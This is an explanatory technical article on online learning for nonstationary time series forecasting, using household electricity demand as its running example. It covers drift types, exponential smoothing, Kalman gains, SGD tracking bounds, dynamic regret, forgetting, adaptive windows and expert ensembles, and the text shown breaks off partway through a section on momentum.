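# Online learning for nonstationary time series forecasting: adapting to distribution shift while keeping updates stable

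## Forecasting one step at a time while the data change

A time series is a sequence of observations in time order, such as a household's electricity use in each half hour. Time series forecasting estimates later values in the sequence from earlier ones. A forecasting model has parameters, which are numbers that determine how it turns recent observations into a forecast. Training is the search for parameters that would have forecast past data well. In online forecasting, the learning algorithm keeps training the model by adjusting its parameters slightly after each new observation.

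The model keeps updating its parameters because the process behind the data changes too. When a family moves out, an electric car arrives or the supplier introduces a night tariff, parameters that suited last year's readings no longer suit this year's. But every new observation contains both information and noise, and parameters that follow the latest readings lose information about earlier ones. Someone therefore has to decide how far one observation may move the parameters.

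Household electricity demand shows most of the difficulties. Smart meters typically record a home's total consumption every 10 to 30 minutes, and suppliers forecast demand from the readings. *NILMFormer* (2025), which covers separating that total into individual appliances, shows two periods in one home's record with drastically different distributions. *Behaviour-Conditioned Neural Processes for Adaptive Residential Short-Term Load Forecasting* (2026) lists changing consumption patterns and customers who are new to the model among the obstacles to forecasting demand for individual homes.

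### The online loop

Suppose a model forecasts demand for each half hour. At 18:30 it uses the most recent readings (the lookback window) to forecast the half hour to 19:00. At 19:00 the meter delivers the true value. A program scores the forecast against it, the learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, and the adjusted model forecasts the half hour to 19:30. *Online Continual Learning for Time Series* (Urettini, Atzeni and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in this order. *Dynamic Multi-period Experts for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Hong, Chae and colleagues, 2026) starts with the adjustment, but the two are equivalent once the loop is running. In both, the program must use each value for scoring before the algorithm trains on it. Otherwise the score reflects data the model has already fitted, a fault called leakage.

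The horizon is the number of future steps that one forecast covers. With half-hourly data, a horizon of 1 covers the next half hour and a horizon of 48 covers the next day. At a horizon of 48, the last true value arrives a day after the forecast, so a full update isn't possible until then.

The simplest alternative is to train once on a fixed stretch of history and never update the parameters, which is enough if the process doesn't change. Periodic retraining is a middle option, in which the operator refits the model every month, say, on the last two years of readings. A refit draws on thousands of observations, so much of the noise averages out, but the parameters can be a month out of date and each refit takes storage and computing time. A single online update is immediate and takes little computation, but it relies on very little data. Definitions of online learning differ. *Multi-task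 Online Learning for Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (2025) counts regular retraining as one form of it, whereas *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) applies the term to models that update continuously as observations arrive.

The adjustment itself usually follows a gradient. A loss function turns each forecast and its true value into one number that is larger the worse the forecast was. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves the parameters the opposite way:

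new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

The factor η is the learning rate. The update norm is the length of the vector by which one update changes the parameters. In plain gradient descent, this norm equals η times the length of the gradient. With a squared-error loss, a very wrong forecast therefore produces a very large update unless something limits it.

### Kinds of drift

A process is stationary if its statistical properties stay the same over time, and nonstationary if they do not. Random variation alone does not make a series nonstationary. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) does not count noise as drift, because the source of the data is still the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) formally defines drift between times t and u as P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_u(X, Y), where X is the inputs, Y is the target and P_t is the probability distribution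 at time t.

This joint distribution can change through real drift, which alters the relation between inputs and target, P(Y | X), or virtual drift, which alters the distribution of the inputs, P(X). Suppose a model forecasts a household's electricity demand from outdoor temperature and time of day. Replacing the gas boiler with a heat pump causes real drift, because the household then uses far more electricity on an equally frosty evening. A winter colder than any on record causes virtual drift if the household responds to each temperature as before, but the model can still fail because it has little data on such temperatures. The two kinds of drift often occur together, and Webb and colleagues reserve the word "pure" for cases where only one occurs. Žliobaitė argues that the distinction is not essential in practice. This is partly true for an online forecaster, since both kinds first appear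 as larger errors, although only real drift makes a previously correct relation wrong.

Papers use the term "concept drift" differently. Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, use it primarily for a change in the relation between inputs and target, while Webb and colleagues use it for any change in their joint distribution. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) divides distribution shift into "concept drift" and "temporal shift".

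Drift also varies in speed. Demand changes abruptly if the tenants move out on the first of the month, and gradually if they replace old appliances over several years. A regime is a period in which the process stays roughly constant. Webb and colleagues call a drift abrupt when the gap between one regime and the next is shorter than a limit chosen for the application. Žliobaitė points out that "gradual" covers two patterns. One is a long series of small steps. In the other, two sources alternate and the new one becomes more frequent, as when somebody works from home one day a week, then two, then four.

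Hong and colleagues distinguish recurring drift, in which an earlier pattern returns, from emergent drift, in which the pattern is new. This distinction matters for memory. Their example of recurring drift is road traffic, where the change from Friday to Saturday resembles the same change a week earlier more than it resembles the change from Thursday to Friday. Their example of emergent drift is the effect of a pandemic on electricity use. Researchers disagree about whether a regular cycle counts as drift. Webb and colleagues include the seasons as cyclical drift, while Žliobaitė excludes periodic seasonality unless its timing is uncertain. Whether a model has to adapt to such a cycle depends largely on its inputs. A model that receives the day of the week can represent weekends with fixed parameters, while a model without calendar inputs has to relearn them every Saturday.

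An outlier is an isolated extreme observation, such as a faulty meter reading, that does not signal a new regime. Webb and colleagues distinguish it from a "blip", a very short regime that contains several observations. Their example is the Cyber Monday sale at an online shop. In household data, a weekend with a houseful of guests would be a similar case.

### A worked example: exponential smoothing

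The simplest online forecaster has a single parameter, the level, which is also its forecast for the next step. Simple exponential smoothing updates it by

new level = old level + η(observation − old level)

with η between 0 and 1. The method dates from the 1950s, and Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2008), in *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*, describe its family as still the most popular in business and industry. It is also gradient descent. Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(observation − level)². Its derivative with respect to the level is level − observation. Subtracting η times this derivative from the old level gives exactly the smoothing formula. Bernardi, Lanconelli and Lauria (2024), in *A Novel Theoretical Framework for Exponential Smoothing*, set out this equivalence and note that each step descends a different loss function, because the target moves. The smoothing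 constant of the classical forecaster is thus a learning rate, and what happens to one number here happens in a more complicated form to the weights of a neural network.

Suppose the level is 100 after a long quiet period and the next observation is 120. Either demand has risen to 120 permanently, or the observation is an outlier and demand returns to 100 immediately. With no other noise, the level changes as follows in each case.

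| Observations since the surprise | Lasting jump, η = 0.1 | Lasting jump, η = 0.5 | Outlier, η = 0.1 | Outlier, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.0 | 110.0 | 102.0 | 110.0 |
| 2 | 103.8 | 115.0 | 101.8 | 105.0 |
| 3 | 105.4 | 117.5 | 101.6 | 102.5 |
| 4 | 106.9 | 118.8 | 101.5 | 101.3 |
| 5 | 108.2 | 119.4 | 101.3 | 100.6 |

After a lasting jump of 20, each update removes a fraction η of the remaining gap between the forecast and the new level. After five updates the gap is 20 × (1 − η)⁵, which is 11.8 with a learning rate of η = 0.1 and 0.6 with η = 0.5. A single outlier of the same size moves the forecast by 2 with η = 0.1 and by 10 with η = 0.5.

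The squared forecast errors from a lasting jump, including the first error, sum to 400/(η(2 − η)), which is about 2,105 with η = 0.1 and 533 with η = 0.5. An outlier adds 400 when it occurs, whatever the learning rate, and its after-effects add 400η/(2 − η), which is about 21 with η = 0.1 and 133 with η = 0.5. The larger learning rate therefore reduces the total by roughly 1,570 for every jump and increases it by roughly 112 for every outlier, so its total is lower unless outliers outnumber jumps by more than 14 to 1. Ordinary noise favors smaller steps because it disturbs the level at every observation, and the best learning rate depends on how much noise and movement the series contains. A Portland State University teaching page, *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*, gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range and describes correcting the whole error as chasing randomness.

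The central difficulty is that a genuine jump and an outlier look identical at the first reading of 120 (first row of the table), so no algorithm that works from the readings alone can treat them differently until later observations arrive. A rule that waits for confirmation makes further large errors after every genuine jump, while a rule that reacts at once spoils the forecasts after every outlier. In a noisy series, even the second reading seldom shows which case it is. Žliobaitė remarks that when a new source appears only occasionally at first, its early examples are easily mistaken for random noise. Blips make the distinction harder still, because several consecutive high readings may come before a return to the old regime.

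### Plasticity, forgetting and two meanings of stability

Plasticity is a model's ability to learn a new pattern quickly. In the example, η = 0.5 gives more plasticity than η = 0.1. Its usual opposite is stability, a word that papers often use without distinguishing its two meanings. Stability can mean resistance to noise and outliers, or it can mean that a model keeps patterns from earlier regimes and still forecasts well when they return. Urettini and colleagues use both meanings. They ask for stability so that a model does not forget recurrent regimes, and elsewhere they call their method stable because its forecasts are less noisy than those of competing methods.

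In exponential smoothing, a small learning rate η protects the level against noise but does not preserve an old regime, because the level is one number and can describe only one regime at a time. After n observations in a new regime, data from before the change keep a weight of (1 − η)ⁿ in the level. With η = 0.1, that is about 4% after 30 observations. With η = 0.01, the same decline takes about 300 observations, or six days of half-hourly readings, so a winter pattern would still be gone long before the next winter.

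A neural network has enough parameters to represent several regimes at once, but updating it on later data can erase an earlier pattern, which is called forgetting. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation vs. Specialized Models*, measured forgetting by training forecasters on four data sets in sequence and testing them again on the earlier ones. SAMformer, a small network with about 100,000 parameters, had an error of 0.33 on a synthetic series of three sine waves after training on that series. After further training on a series of ten sine waves with unrelated periods, its error on the three-wave series rose to 2.86, about one and a half times the error of the same network with random weights.

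The experiment used a sequence designed to provoke this forgetting, and it trained the network in separate stages with many passes over each data set, whereas an online forecaster makes one small update per observation. The damage was milder on the real energy series (residential demand, solar output, a single private household and wind output). Training on any one of these series always left the network with a lower error on the others than random weights gave. How much an online forecaster forgets therefore depends on how much successive regimes conflict.

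Remembering an old regime, such as last winter's, also helps a forecaster little if nothing like it returns. *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims. One-step-ahead forecasting aims only to predict the next value, while online continual learning, the branch of machine learning that studies forgetting, aims for a model that performs consistently on past and future data.

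Recent data can be the wrong data to follow. Hong and colleagues compared PROCEED, an online method that relies on the most recent data, with a linear regression fitted to four past examples taken at weekly intervals. The regression had the lower error at moments when road traffic switched to a familiar weekly pattern. These moments were selected, and Hong and colleagues describe PROCEED as generally effective, so the comparison doesn't show that the regression is better overall. The most common remedy is experience replay, which mixes stored past examples into each update.

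### Error measures and kinds of evidence

Papers in this literature often report two measures of forecast error. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between forecasts and true values. Squaring gives large errors more weight. One error of 20 adds as much as a hundred errors of 2, so a few outliers can determine which method has the lower MSE. The MSE also depends on the units and scaling of the data, so an MSE of 0.5 on one series can't be compared directly with 0.5 on another.

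The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) removes the units by dividing the model's mean absolute error by that of a naive forecast on the training data. The naive forecast repeats the last value one step ahead. At horizon 1, a MASE below 1 means that the model's average error is smaller than the naive forecast's was in training. Urettini and colleagues point out that this interpretation fails at longer horizons, because the model forecasts many steps ahead and the naive forecast only one. For example, suppose that repeating the last half hour's demand gives an average error of 0.2 kilowatts, and that a model's average error over the next day is 0.3 kilowatts. The model's MASE is 1.5, even though repeating the last value for the whole day might give an average error of 0.6 kilowatts.

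Evidence on how large updates should be comes from proofs, simulations, benchmarks and working systems, which are useful for different questions. A proof covers every series that meets its assumptions. Bernardi and colleagues, for example, bound the long-run error of exponential smoothing, assuming that the underlying trend never moves by more than a constant K in one step. If jumps of 20 can occur, K must be at least 20 for the whole series, and the bound becomes too loose to be of much use. In a simulation, the researcher sets the drift, which may be unrealistic, but therefore knows the best parameters at every moment and can separate error due to noise from error due to late adaptation.

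Benchmarks use recorded series, in which drift and outliers are not controlled. Urettini and colleagues train on the first 20% of each series, validate on the next 5% and run the online loop over the remaining 75%. Nobody knows the true regimes in such data, so a better score does not show whether a method adapted faster, resisted noise or remembered more. The score is also valid only if each forecast uses data that would have been available at the time, and *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) argues that methods for adapting a trained forecaster during use mostly overlook leakage. A deployed system must also deal with late data, computing costs and the consequences of bad forecasts. Operators normally run one version at a time, and unless they run the old version in parallel, a fall in error after a change to the system may only reflect a calmer month.

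## Theory: how large each update should be

The smoothing example had one jump and one outlier. If the true level instead moves a little at every step, and every reading contains noise, a short calculation gives the exact best learning rate. It splits the error into lag and noise, as does the theory for models with many parameters.

### One parameter that follows a random walk

Suppose the true level of demand follows a random walk, changing at each step by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance q. Each reading equals the true level plus noise of variance r. Exponential smoothing tracks the level with a fixed learning rate η, which engineers call the gain.

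Let e be the true level minus the forecast just before a reading arrives. The update removes a fraction η of this error but lets in the same fraction of the reading's noise, and then the true level moves again:

next e = (1 − η)e − η × noise + move

The three terms are independent, so their variances add. After a long run the expected squared error P no longer changes from step to step, which means that P = (1 − η)²P + η²r + q. Solving for P gives

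P = (q + η²r)/(η(2 − η))

The part containing q is lag, which shrinks as η grows, and the part containing r is absorbed noise, which grows with η. With q = 0.01 and r = 1, the two parts are as follows.

| Learning rate η | Lag | Noise | Squared error P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.005 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.333 | 0.347 |

These are errors in the level. The forecast error an operator can measure also includes the noise in the next reading, which adds r = 1 to every row. A learning rate of 0.5 therefore more than triples the squared error in the level but raises the measured squared error by only 22%, from 1.105 to 1.347. This is one reason it is hard to tune a learning rate on a short, noisy record.

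The Kalman filter, a 1960 method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, computes the best gain by tracking P from one reading to the next. At each reading, it sets the gain to P/(P + r), the share of the expected squared surprise that comes from error in the level. The update reduces P to (1 − gain)P, and the next move of the true level adds q. If P starts at 1, the gains are 0.50, 0.34, 0.26 and 0.21, eventually settling at 0.095. The settled gain η satisfies η² = (q/r)(1 − η), and setting the derivative of the formula for P to zero gives the same equation. When q is much smaller than r, the best gain is roughly √(q/r).

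If q rises from 0.01 to 0.25, the best gain rises from 0.095 to 0.39. A forecaster that keeps the old gain then has a squared error of 1.43, compared with 0.64 at the best gain. Using a gain of 0.39 when q is only 0.01 gives a squared error of 0.26 instead of 0.105. In both cases the error is a little over twice the minimum. A gain that is wrong by a factor of √2 adds only about 6% to the squared error when q/r is small.

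The filter needs q and r in advance, and its gains depend only on these variances and the starting value of P, not on the readings. It moves the level by the same fraction of the surprise whether the surprise is 1 or 20, so it doesn't help distinguish a jump from an outlier. Robust filters, covered later, make the gain depend on the reading.

### The bound for stochastic gradient descent

For a model with many parameters there is usually no exact formula, but there are upper bounds. Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on noisy gradients such as those from single observations. They assume that the loss always curves upward, with curvature between μ and L in every direction. The gradient noise averages zero given everything that came before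 and has variance at most σ². The best parameters move by at most Δ per step, in the root-mean-square sense. For small enough η, the expected squared tracking error after t steps is then at most a constant times

exp(−ημt/2) × (initial squared error) + σ²η/μ + 4Δ²/(μ²η²)

The exponential term comes from the starting position. It shrinks faster with a larger learning rate or a steeper loss, because each update then removes a larger share of the remaining distance. The term σ²η/μ is the error that noise adds through the updates. The term 4Δ²/(μ²η²) comes from lag. Each update closes at least a fraction of about ημ of the gap to the target, so a target that moves Δ per step can stay up to about Δ/(ημ) ahead. Squaring this distance gives the lag term up to a constant factor. The last two terms do not shrink however long the model trains.

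Setting the derivative of the floor to zero gives

η = (8Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3)

and a minimum floor of 3(Δσ²/μ²)^(2/3), of which noise makes up two thirds and lag one third. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, had derived the same bound without the factor 4, which gives (2Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3). The two rates differ by a factor of about 1.6. Since both bounds hold only up to a constant, the theory gives no ground for preferring either number. What it does establish is the scaling: eight times as much movement per step calls for four times the learning rate.

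Both papers cap the learning rate at 1/(2L), because larger steps can overshoot where the loss curves most. Cutler and colleagues show that the cap takes effect once Δ/σ, the target's speed relative to the noise, reaches √(μ/(16L³)). Above that threshold, the best allowed rate is 1/(2L).

### Why steady drift needs larger steps than a random walk

The bound has a cube root where the result for the random walk had a square root. In terms of the typical movement per step, Δ = √q, the best gain for a slow random walk is about Δ/σ, while the bound gives a rate proportional to (Δ/σ)^(2/3). They differ because the bound uses only the size of the moves, so it has to cover the case in which every move is in the same direction and the level travels Δn over n steps. The moves of a random walk partly cancel, so its level typically travels only Δ√n.

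Suppose the level follows a random walk with steps of size 0.1, and the observation noise has variance 1. With a gain of η = 0.1, the forecast of the level has a mean squared error of 0.105. If the level instead rises by 0.1 at every step, the forecast eventually lags the level by 1 (0.1/0.1), and the mean squared error is 1.05. The best gain for the steady rise is about 0.31, which reduces the error to 0.29.

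The general formula is therefore a poor tuning rule when the drift has no direction. With μ = 1, Δ = 0.1 and σ² = 1, it gives η = 0.43, which produces a squared error of 0.29 on the random walk, nearly three times the minimum. Household demand probably drifts in both ways, climbing steadily through autumn and wandering from day to day. A model with a trend or a temperature input can represent the autumn climb directly, leaving less of it for the updates to track.

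### Starting fast and forgetting old drift

The best constant rate is small, so a model that uses it from the beginning reaches the floor slowly. Cutler and colleagues prove that a decreasing schedule reaches the floor sooner when drift is low relative to noise. The schedule holds a high learning rate for a while, moves it halfway to the best constant rate, and repeats. The Kalman gains above follow a similar path from 0.50 down to 0.095. Such a schedule is designed for a single large error at the start. If the tenants change after the rate has come down, the model is again far from the best parameters but can only approach them in small steps.

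An operator runs the forecaster only once, so a bound on the average over many runs is also of limited use. Both papers therefore prove versions of the bound that hold with high probability for a single run. In Sahu and colleagues' version, the weight on each past movement of the target shrinks by a factor of 1 − ημ/2 per step. With η = 0.1 and μ = 1, a movement 100 steps ago has a weight of about 0.6%. One volatile week in spring therefore doesn't keep the bound loose for the rest of the year, as it would if the bound depended on the largest movement ever. Sahu and colleagues also extend the analysis to momentum, which the next section covers.

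### Dynamic regret

Tracking error measures distance between parameters, whereas online convex optimization, another branch of the theory, measures loss and needs no assumption about how the data arise. Its older performance measure is static regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single set of parameters chosen with hindsight. This comparison is too easy if the process changes. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives an example that amounts to forecasting a target that is 0 for the first half of the series and 1 for the second, with squared-error loss. The best fixed forecast is 0.5, which loses 0.25 at every step. A learner that matches it has zero static regret but loses T/4 more over T steps than a forecaster that follows the target.

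Dynamic regret compares the learner's total loss with that of the best parameters at each step, rather than with that of a single fixed set. If it grows more slowly than the number of steps T (sublinear regret), the average gap per step tends to zero. Martin Zinkevich introduced the measure in 2003 and analyzed plain online gradient descent. *Nonstationary Nonparametric Online Learning* (Bedi, Koppel and colleagues, 2019) lists the resulting bound for convex losses as order (1 + W)√T, where the path length W is the total distance that the best parameters travel. Cutler and colleagues cite a 2018 method by Zhang and colleagues with a bound of order √(T(1 + W)). For T = 10,000 and W = 100, ignoring constants, the older bound is about 10,100, which allows an average gap of about 1 per step, while the newer one is about 1,000.

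Besbes and colleagues measure change in the loss functions instead of the parameters. For each step, they take the largest change in the loss at any parameter value, and their variation budget V limits the sum of these changes over all steps. This allows both slow continuous change and sudden shocks. They prove the following best possible growth rates for learners that see noisy gradients.

| Loss | No change over time | Budget V |
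|---|---|---|
| Convex | √T | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| Strongly convex (curvature at least μ) | log T | √(VT) |

A simple procedure achieves these rates by restarting an ordinary online algorithm every n steps. Within a batch, the algorithm's regret against the best fixed parameters is of order √n for convex losses, so the T/n batches together contribute about T/√n. This term is larger for short batches because each restart discards data. Treating each batch as if nothing changed inside it adds at most 2nV, which grows with n because longer batches mix old regimes with new. The two terms balance when n is about (T/V)^(2/3), which gives the rate in the table. With T = 10,000 and V = 10, the algorithm restarts about every 100 steps.

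### Why regret stays linear if drift never slows

Besbes and colleagues prove that if V grows in proportion to T, every algorithm has regret proportional to T. For example, suppose a coin toss sets the target to 0 or 1 every ten steps. No algorithm can know the result at the first step after each toss, so even the best forecast, 0.5, has a squared error of 0.25. Expected regret is therefore at least 0.025T, even if the algorithm forecasts the other nine steps perfectly.

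Forecasts can be useful even when regret is linear. On the random walk with q = 0.01 and r = 1, the Kalman filter has the lowest possible squared error for a linear method, but its squared error indefinitely averages 0.105 more per step than that of a forecaster who knows the true level. Besbes and colleagues note that changing processes in the Kalman filter literature typically have linear variation. Their sublinear results cover processes that never stop changing but change less and less over time, for example with moves that shrink like 1/√t or jumps that become rarer. These results don't cover a household whose tenants change every few years indefinitely.

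For such a series, regret per step is the useful measure. Under a convex loss it is of order (V/T)^(1/3), so an eightfold reduction in the rate of change only halves it. For strongly convex losses, Huang and Wang (2023) prove in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order T^(1/3)W^(2/3), for a fixed number of parameters and fixed noise. If the best parameters move Δ at every step, W = ΔT and the regret per step is of order Δ^(2/3), the same power of Δ as in the floor for SGD at its best learning rate. A better algorithm can therefore improve the constant or exploit a pattern in the drift, but it can't improve the worst-case scaling.

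### Online autoregressive models

An autoregressive model forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of recent values. An ARMA (autoregressive moving average) model adds a weighted sum of recent noise terms. Anava, Hazan and colleagues (2013) applied regret theory to these models in *Online Learning for Time Series Prediction*. A learner can't observe the noise terms, so it can't compute the ARMA forecast even with the right coefficients. They instead learn a longer, purely autoregressive model. They assume that the absolute weights on past noise sum to less than 1, so the influence of old values decays geometrically and on the order of log T extra lags are enough.

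For squared error, an online Newton method provably has regret of order k log T + j log² T against the best fixed ARMA model with k past values and j past noise terms. The method rescales each gradient with a matrix that accumulates all earlier gradients. For general convex losses, online gradient descent has regret of order √T. Both bounds are on static regret, so they guarantee that the learner's average loss will approach that of the best constant coefficients, which is of limited value if the right coefficients change.

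Anava and colleagues tested changing coefficients in simulations. In one, the coefficients moved slowly and linearly from one set to another, and the Newton method had the lowest error. This is surprising because its matrix never discounts old data, which makes later steps smaller, and Anava and colleagues describe the method as less adaptive than gradient descent. Noise may have been a larger problem than the slow drift. The simulation used only one speed of drift, so it does not show how the methods would rank if the coefficients moved faster.

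### Forgetting factors

The formulas for the best learning rate or restart length all require the amount of drift, which a forecaster doesn't know in advance. One option is to estimate from past data how quickly old observations become less useful. A forgetting factor λ, slightly below 1, represents this rate by giving an observation i steps old the weight λ^i when the model is fitted. For a single level, this is exponential smoothing again, with η = 1 − λ. For regression models, the forecaster can refit the whole model to the weighted history instead of taking one gradient step.

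Bennett and Clarkson (2022), in *Time Series Prediction under Distribution Shift using Differentiable Forgetting*, chose the weights based on forecast error over the 100 observations before the test period. They simulated series of 3,000 values, in which each value was the previous one times a coefficient, plus noise, and scored forecasts of the last 25. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, over 192 simulations. The noise alone contributes 2.5 to this figure.

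| Method | Coefficient drifts steadily | Coefficient switches twice | No drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All history, equal weights | 17.2 | 4.00 | 2.54 |
| Recent window, equal weights | 3.10 | 2.62 | 2.57 |
| Coefficients modeled as a random walk | 3.30 | 2.73 | 2.60 |
| Exponential forgetting, grid search | 3.00 | 2.63 | 2.58 |
| Exponential forgetting, gradient search | 17.2 | 3.96 | 2.55 |
| Flexible decay curve, gradient search | 2.80 | 2.60 | 2.57 |

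Forgetting raises the error only slightly when there is no drift (2.58 against 2.54) and lowers it greatly when there is. The method used to find the decay rate also matters. Grid search tries a list of values, while gradient search follows the slope of the validation error. For the same exponential curve, gradient search did about as badly as no forgetting in both drifting series, so it had probably settled on a decay rate near zero. Forgetting helped much less on real data. For the daily volatility of 15 exchange-traded funds, the flexible curve had a mean squared error of 8.76 and equal weights 8.77, both multiplied by 100,000. A decay rate chosen on a single validation period also suits the future only if drift continues at its recent speed.

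### Windows chosen from data

Huang and Wang choose a new window of past data at every step. A longer window averages out more noise but may include old regimes, so they look for the longest window consistent with recent data. They fit the model on windows of increasing length, then compare each window's model with the model from every shorter window, using the data in the shorter window. They reject the longer window if its model is worse on that data by more than a threshold, and they keep the longest window that passes every comparison. The threshold falls as the shorter window grows, because the same gap is less likely to be due to chance over thirty days than over three.

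For a simple level, the test amounts to comparing two averages. Shortly after demand jumps from 100 to 120, the average of the last four readings is near 120, while the average of the last hundred is still near 101. Unless the noise is large, the hundred-reading window fails the test. After a single outlier, the most recent reading also disagrees with the longer average, but the threshold for a one-reading window is high. The method therefore waits for more readings to confirm a shift, and the thresholds set how much confirmation is enough.

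The procedure's regret depends on how many stretches the series divides into, where a stretch is a period in which the best parameters move too little to detect through the noise. This count is often a better measure of difficulty than path length. For example, if the best parameter moves back and forth by 1/√T at every step, the path length grows to √T, and the bound based on path length is of order T^(2/3). But the whole series counts as one stretch, so the regret is only logarithmic. The procedure needs no estimate of drift, and it matches the best possible worst-case rate up to logarithmic factors.

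Huang and Wang tested the adaptive method on two recorded series, one of which was daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria from January 2016 to October 2020. A linear regression estimated each day's demand from that day's temperatures, rainfall and sunshine. Among fixed windows ranging from one day to the full record, 30 days gave the lowest error, and the adaptive method did about as well. A real forecast would have to use predicted weather instead, so it would be less accurate.

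The staffing task was to choose weekly nurse numbers from emergency visits for vomiting in New York City between 2019 and 2023, with a cost of 0.7 for each nurse too few and 0.3 for each nurse too many. The adaptive method beat all seven fixed windows, reducing costs by 3% compared with the best and 64% compared with the worst. A hospital could have identified the best window only afterwards. The period includes the COVID-19 pandemic, and methods that used data more than six months old cost twice as much as using the previous week alone.

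The method still needs some tuning because its threshold contains a constant, which Huang and Wang set to 10 for electricity, 5 for staffing and 0.3 or 0.5 in their simulations. They leave self-adjusting thresholds to future work. The efficient version also deletes data from before a detected change, so it can't reuse that data if last winter's pattern returns.

### Several learners at different speeds

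A forecaster can also avoid choosing one learning rate by running several learners with different rates and combining their forecasts. Huang and Wang describe such ensembles as the usual way for online gradient methods to adapt to unknown drift. Seven learners with rates doubling from 0.01 to 0.64 include one within a factor of √2 of any rate in that range. If the range includes the best rate for a slow random walk, the closest learner's squared error in the level is within about 6% of the minimum, as calculated above.

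Exponential weights is the standard rule for combining learners. After each observation, the rule multiplies every learner's weight by exp(−η × its loss), where η is a positive constant, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the learners' forecasts. If the loss is convex in the forecast and always lies between 0 and 1, then with a suitable η the combined forecast's total loss over T steps exceeds that of the best of K learners by at most √(T ln K/2). With ten learners and 10,000 steps, this bound is about 107, or roughly 0.01 per step.

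That guarantee again concerns the best single learner over the whole period. Suppose a slow learner's loss is 0.2 lower than a fast learner's at each of 200 quiet steps, and a = 0.5. Each step multiplies the ratio of the fast learner's weight to the slow one's by exp(−0.1), so after 200 steps the ratio is exp(−20), about two in a billion. If demand then shifts and the fast learner's loss becomes 2 lower per step, it still needs 20 steps to regain equal weight, and by then a fast learner is of little use.

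Fixed share corrects this by adding one operation. After each update, every learner gives up a small fraction α of its weight, and the rule divides the total equally among all of them:

new weight = (1 − α) × weight + α/K

With α = 0.01 in the same example, the fast learner's weight never falls below about 5%, and it overtakes the slow one after three steps instead of 20. The drawback is that the fast learner still contributes 5% of the forecast throughout the quiet period. The right α depends on how often the best learner changes, so the forecaster still has to guess this, though a wrong guess usually does less harm than a wrong learning rate. Running K learners also takes about K times the computation, which is negligible for exponential smoothing but substantial for a large neural network.

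A learner can adapt to unknown drift even if it receives only a noisy loss at the point it chose, without a gradient. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) proves a regret of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3) in this setting without requiring V in advance, but the bound also contains the square of the number of parameters. For a network with 100,000 parameters that factor is ten billion, which makes the bound too large to be a useful guarantee in practice.

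### What convexity leaves open for neural networks

Squared error is convex in the coefficients of a linear model but generally not in the weights of a neural network, so the usual convexity requirement excludes most deep networks, as Bedi and colleagues point out. The tracking bounds are also not well defined for these networks, because swapping two hidden units leaves every forecast unchanged, so there is no single set of best weights from which to measure Δ. Many directions in weight space have almost no curvature, and as μ approaches zero, both the recommended learning rate and the error floor grow without limit. Sahu and colleagues expect their proof to extend to some weaker conditions, such as strong convexity only near the solution, but they have not proved this.

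Dynamic regret has a related problem because it compares the learner's loss with the global minimum at every step, which gradient descent may never find. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (Hallak, 2026) replaces dynamic regret with a different sum. When there are no constraints or penalty terms, this sum is the total length of the gradients at the learner's parameters. A small sum means that the parameters are usually near points where the loss is locally flat, though such points may still give poor forecasts. Even this weaker regret can't be sublinear unless the total change in the gradients over time is limited.

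Hallak also shows that a learner can completely fail to adapt and still score perfectly under an older criterion, which averages the loss over a recent window before measuring the gradient. If the loss alternates between Mx and −Mx, with x between −1 and 1, its average over any window with an even number of steps is zero. A learner that stays at x = 0 then scores perfectly, even though its loss at every step is M higher than that of the best choice for that step.

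Some results carry over to neural networks. The guarantee for exponential weights requires the loss to be convex in the forecast, not in the parameters, so it holds for any set of neural networks whose losses are bounded. The guarantee is only relative to the networks in the set, and it does not ensure that any of them has a good learning rate. Huang and Wang prove a version of their window method for losses that need not be convex, but the method must find a near-optimal fit for every window it considers, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

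## Theory and simulation: momentum and Adam when the target moves

The learning rates above are for plain gradient descent, which uses each gradient once. Neural forecasters are usually trained with momentum or Adam, which both reuse old gradients. Averaging over old gradients reduces noise, but if the best parameters move, the older gradients point to where those parameters used to be. According to recent theory, this makes momentum worse than gradient descent under drift. Much of the difference disappears when the two methods have comparable learning rates.

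### Momentum as a larger learning rate

Heavy-ball momentum, which Boris Polyak introduced in the 1960s, stores a velocity v with one entry per parameter:

new v = β × old v − η × gradient

new parameters = old parameters + new v

Each gradient moves the parameters by η times its value immediately, by ηβ times that value one step later, by ηβ² times that value two steps later, and so on. These multipliers sum to η/(1 − β), the effective learning rate, which is ten times η when β = 0.9. Nesterov momentum, a common variant, computes the gradient at the point where the old velocity would carry the parameters.

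Momentum became popular because it speeds up training when gradients are exact. If the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest, heavy-ball momentum with the best settings eventually reduces the distance to the minimum by about 18% per step, compared with 2% for plain gradient descent with the best step size. At those rates, reducing the distance a hundredfold takes about 23 steps instead of 230.

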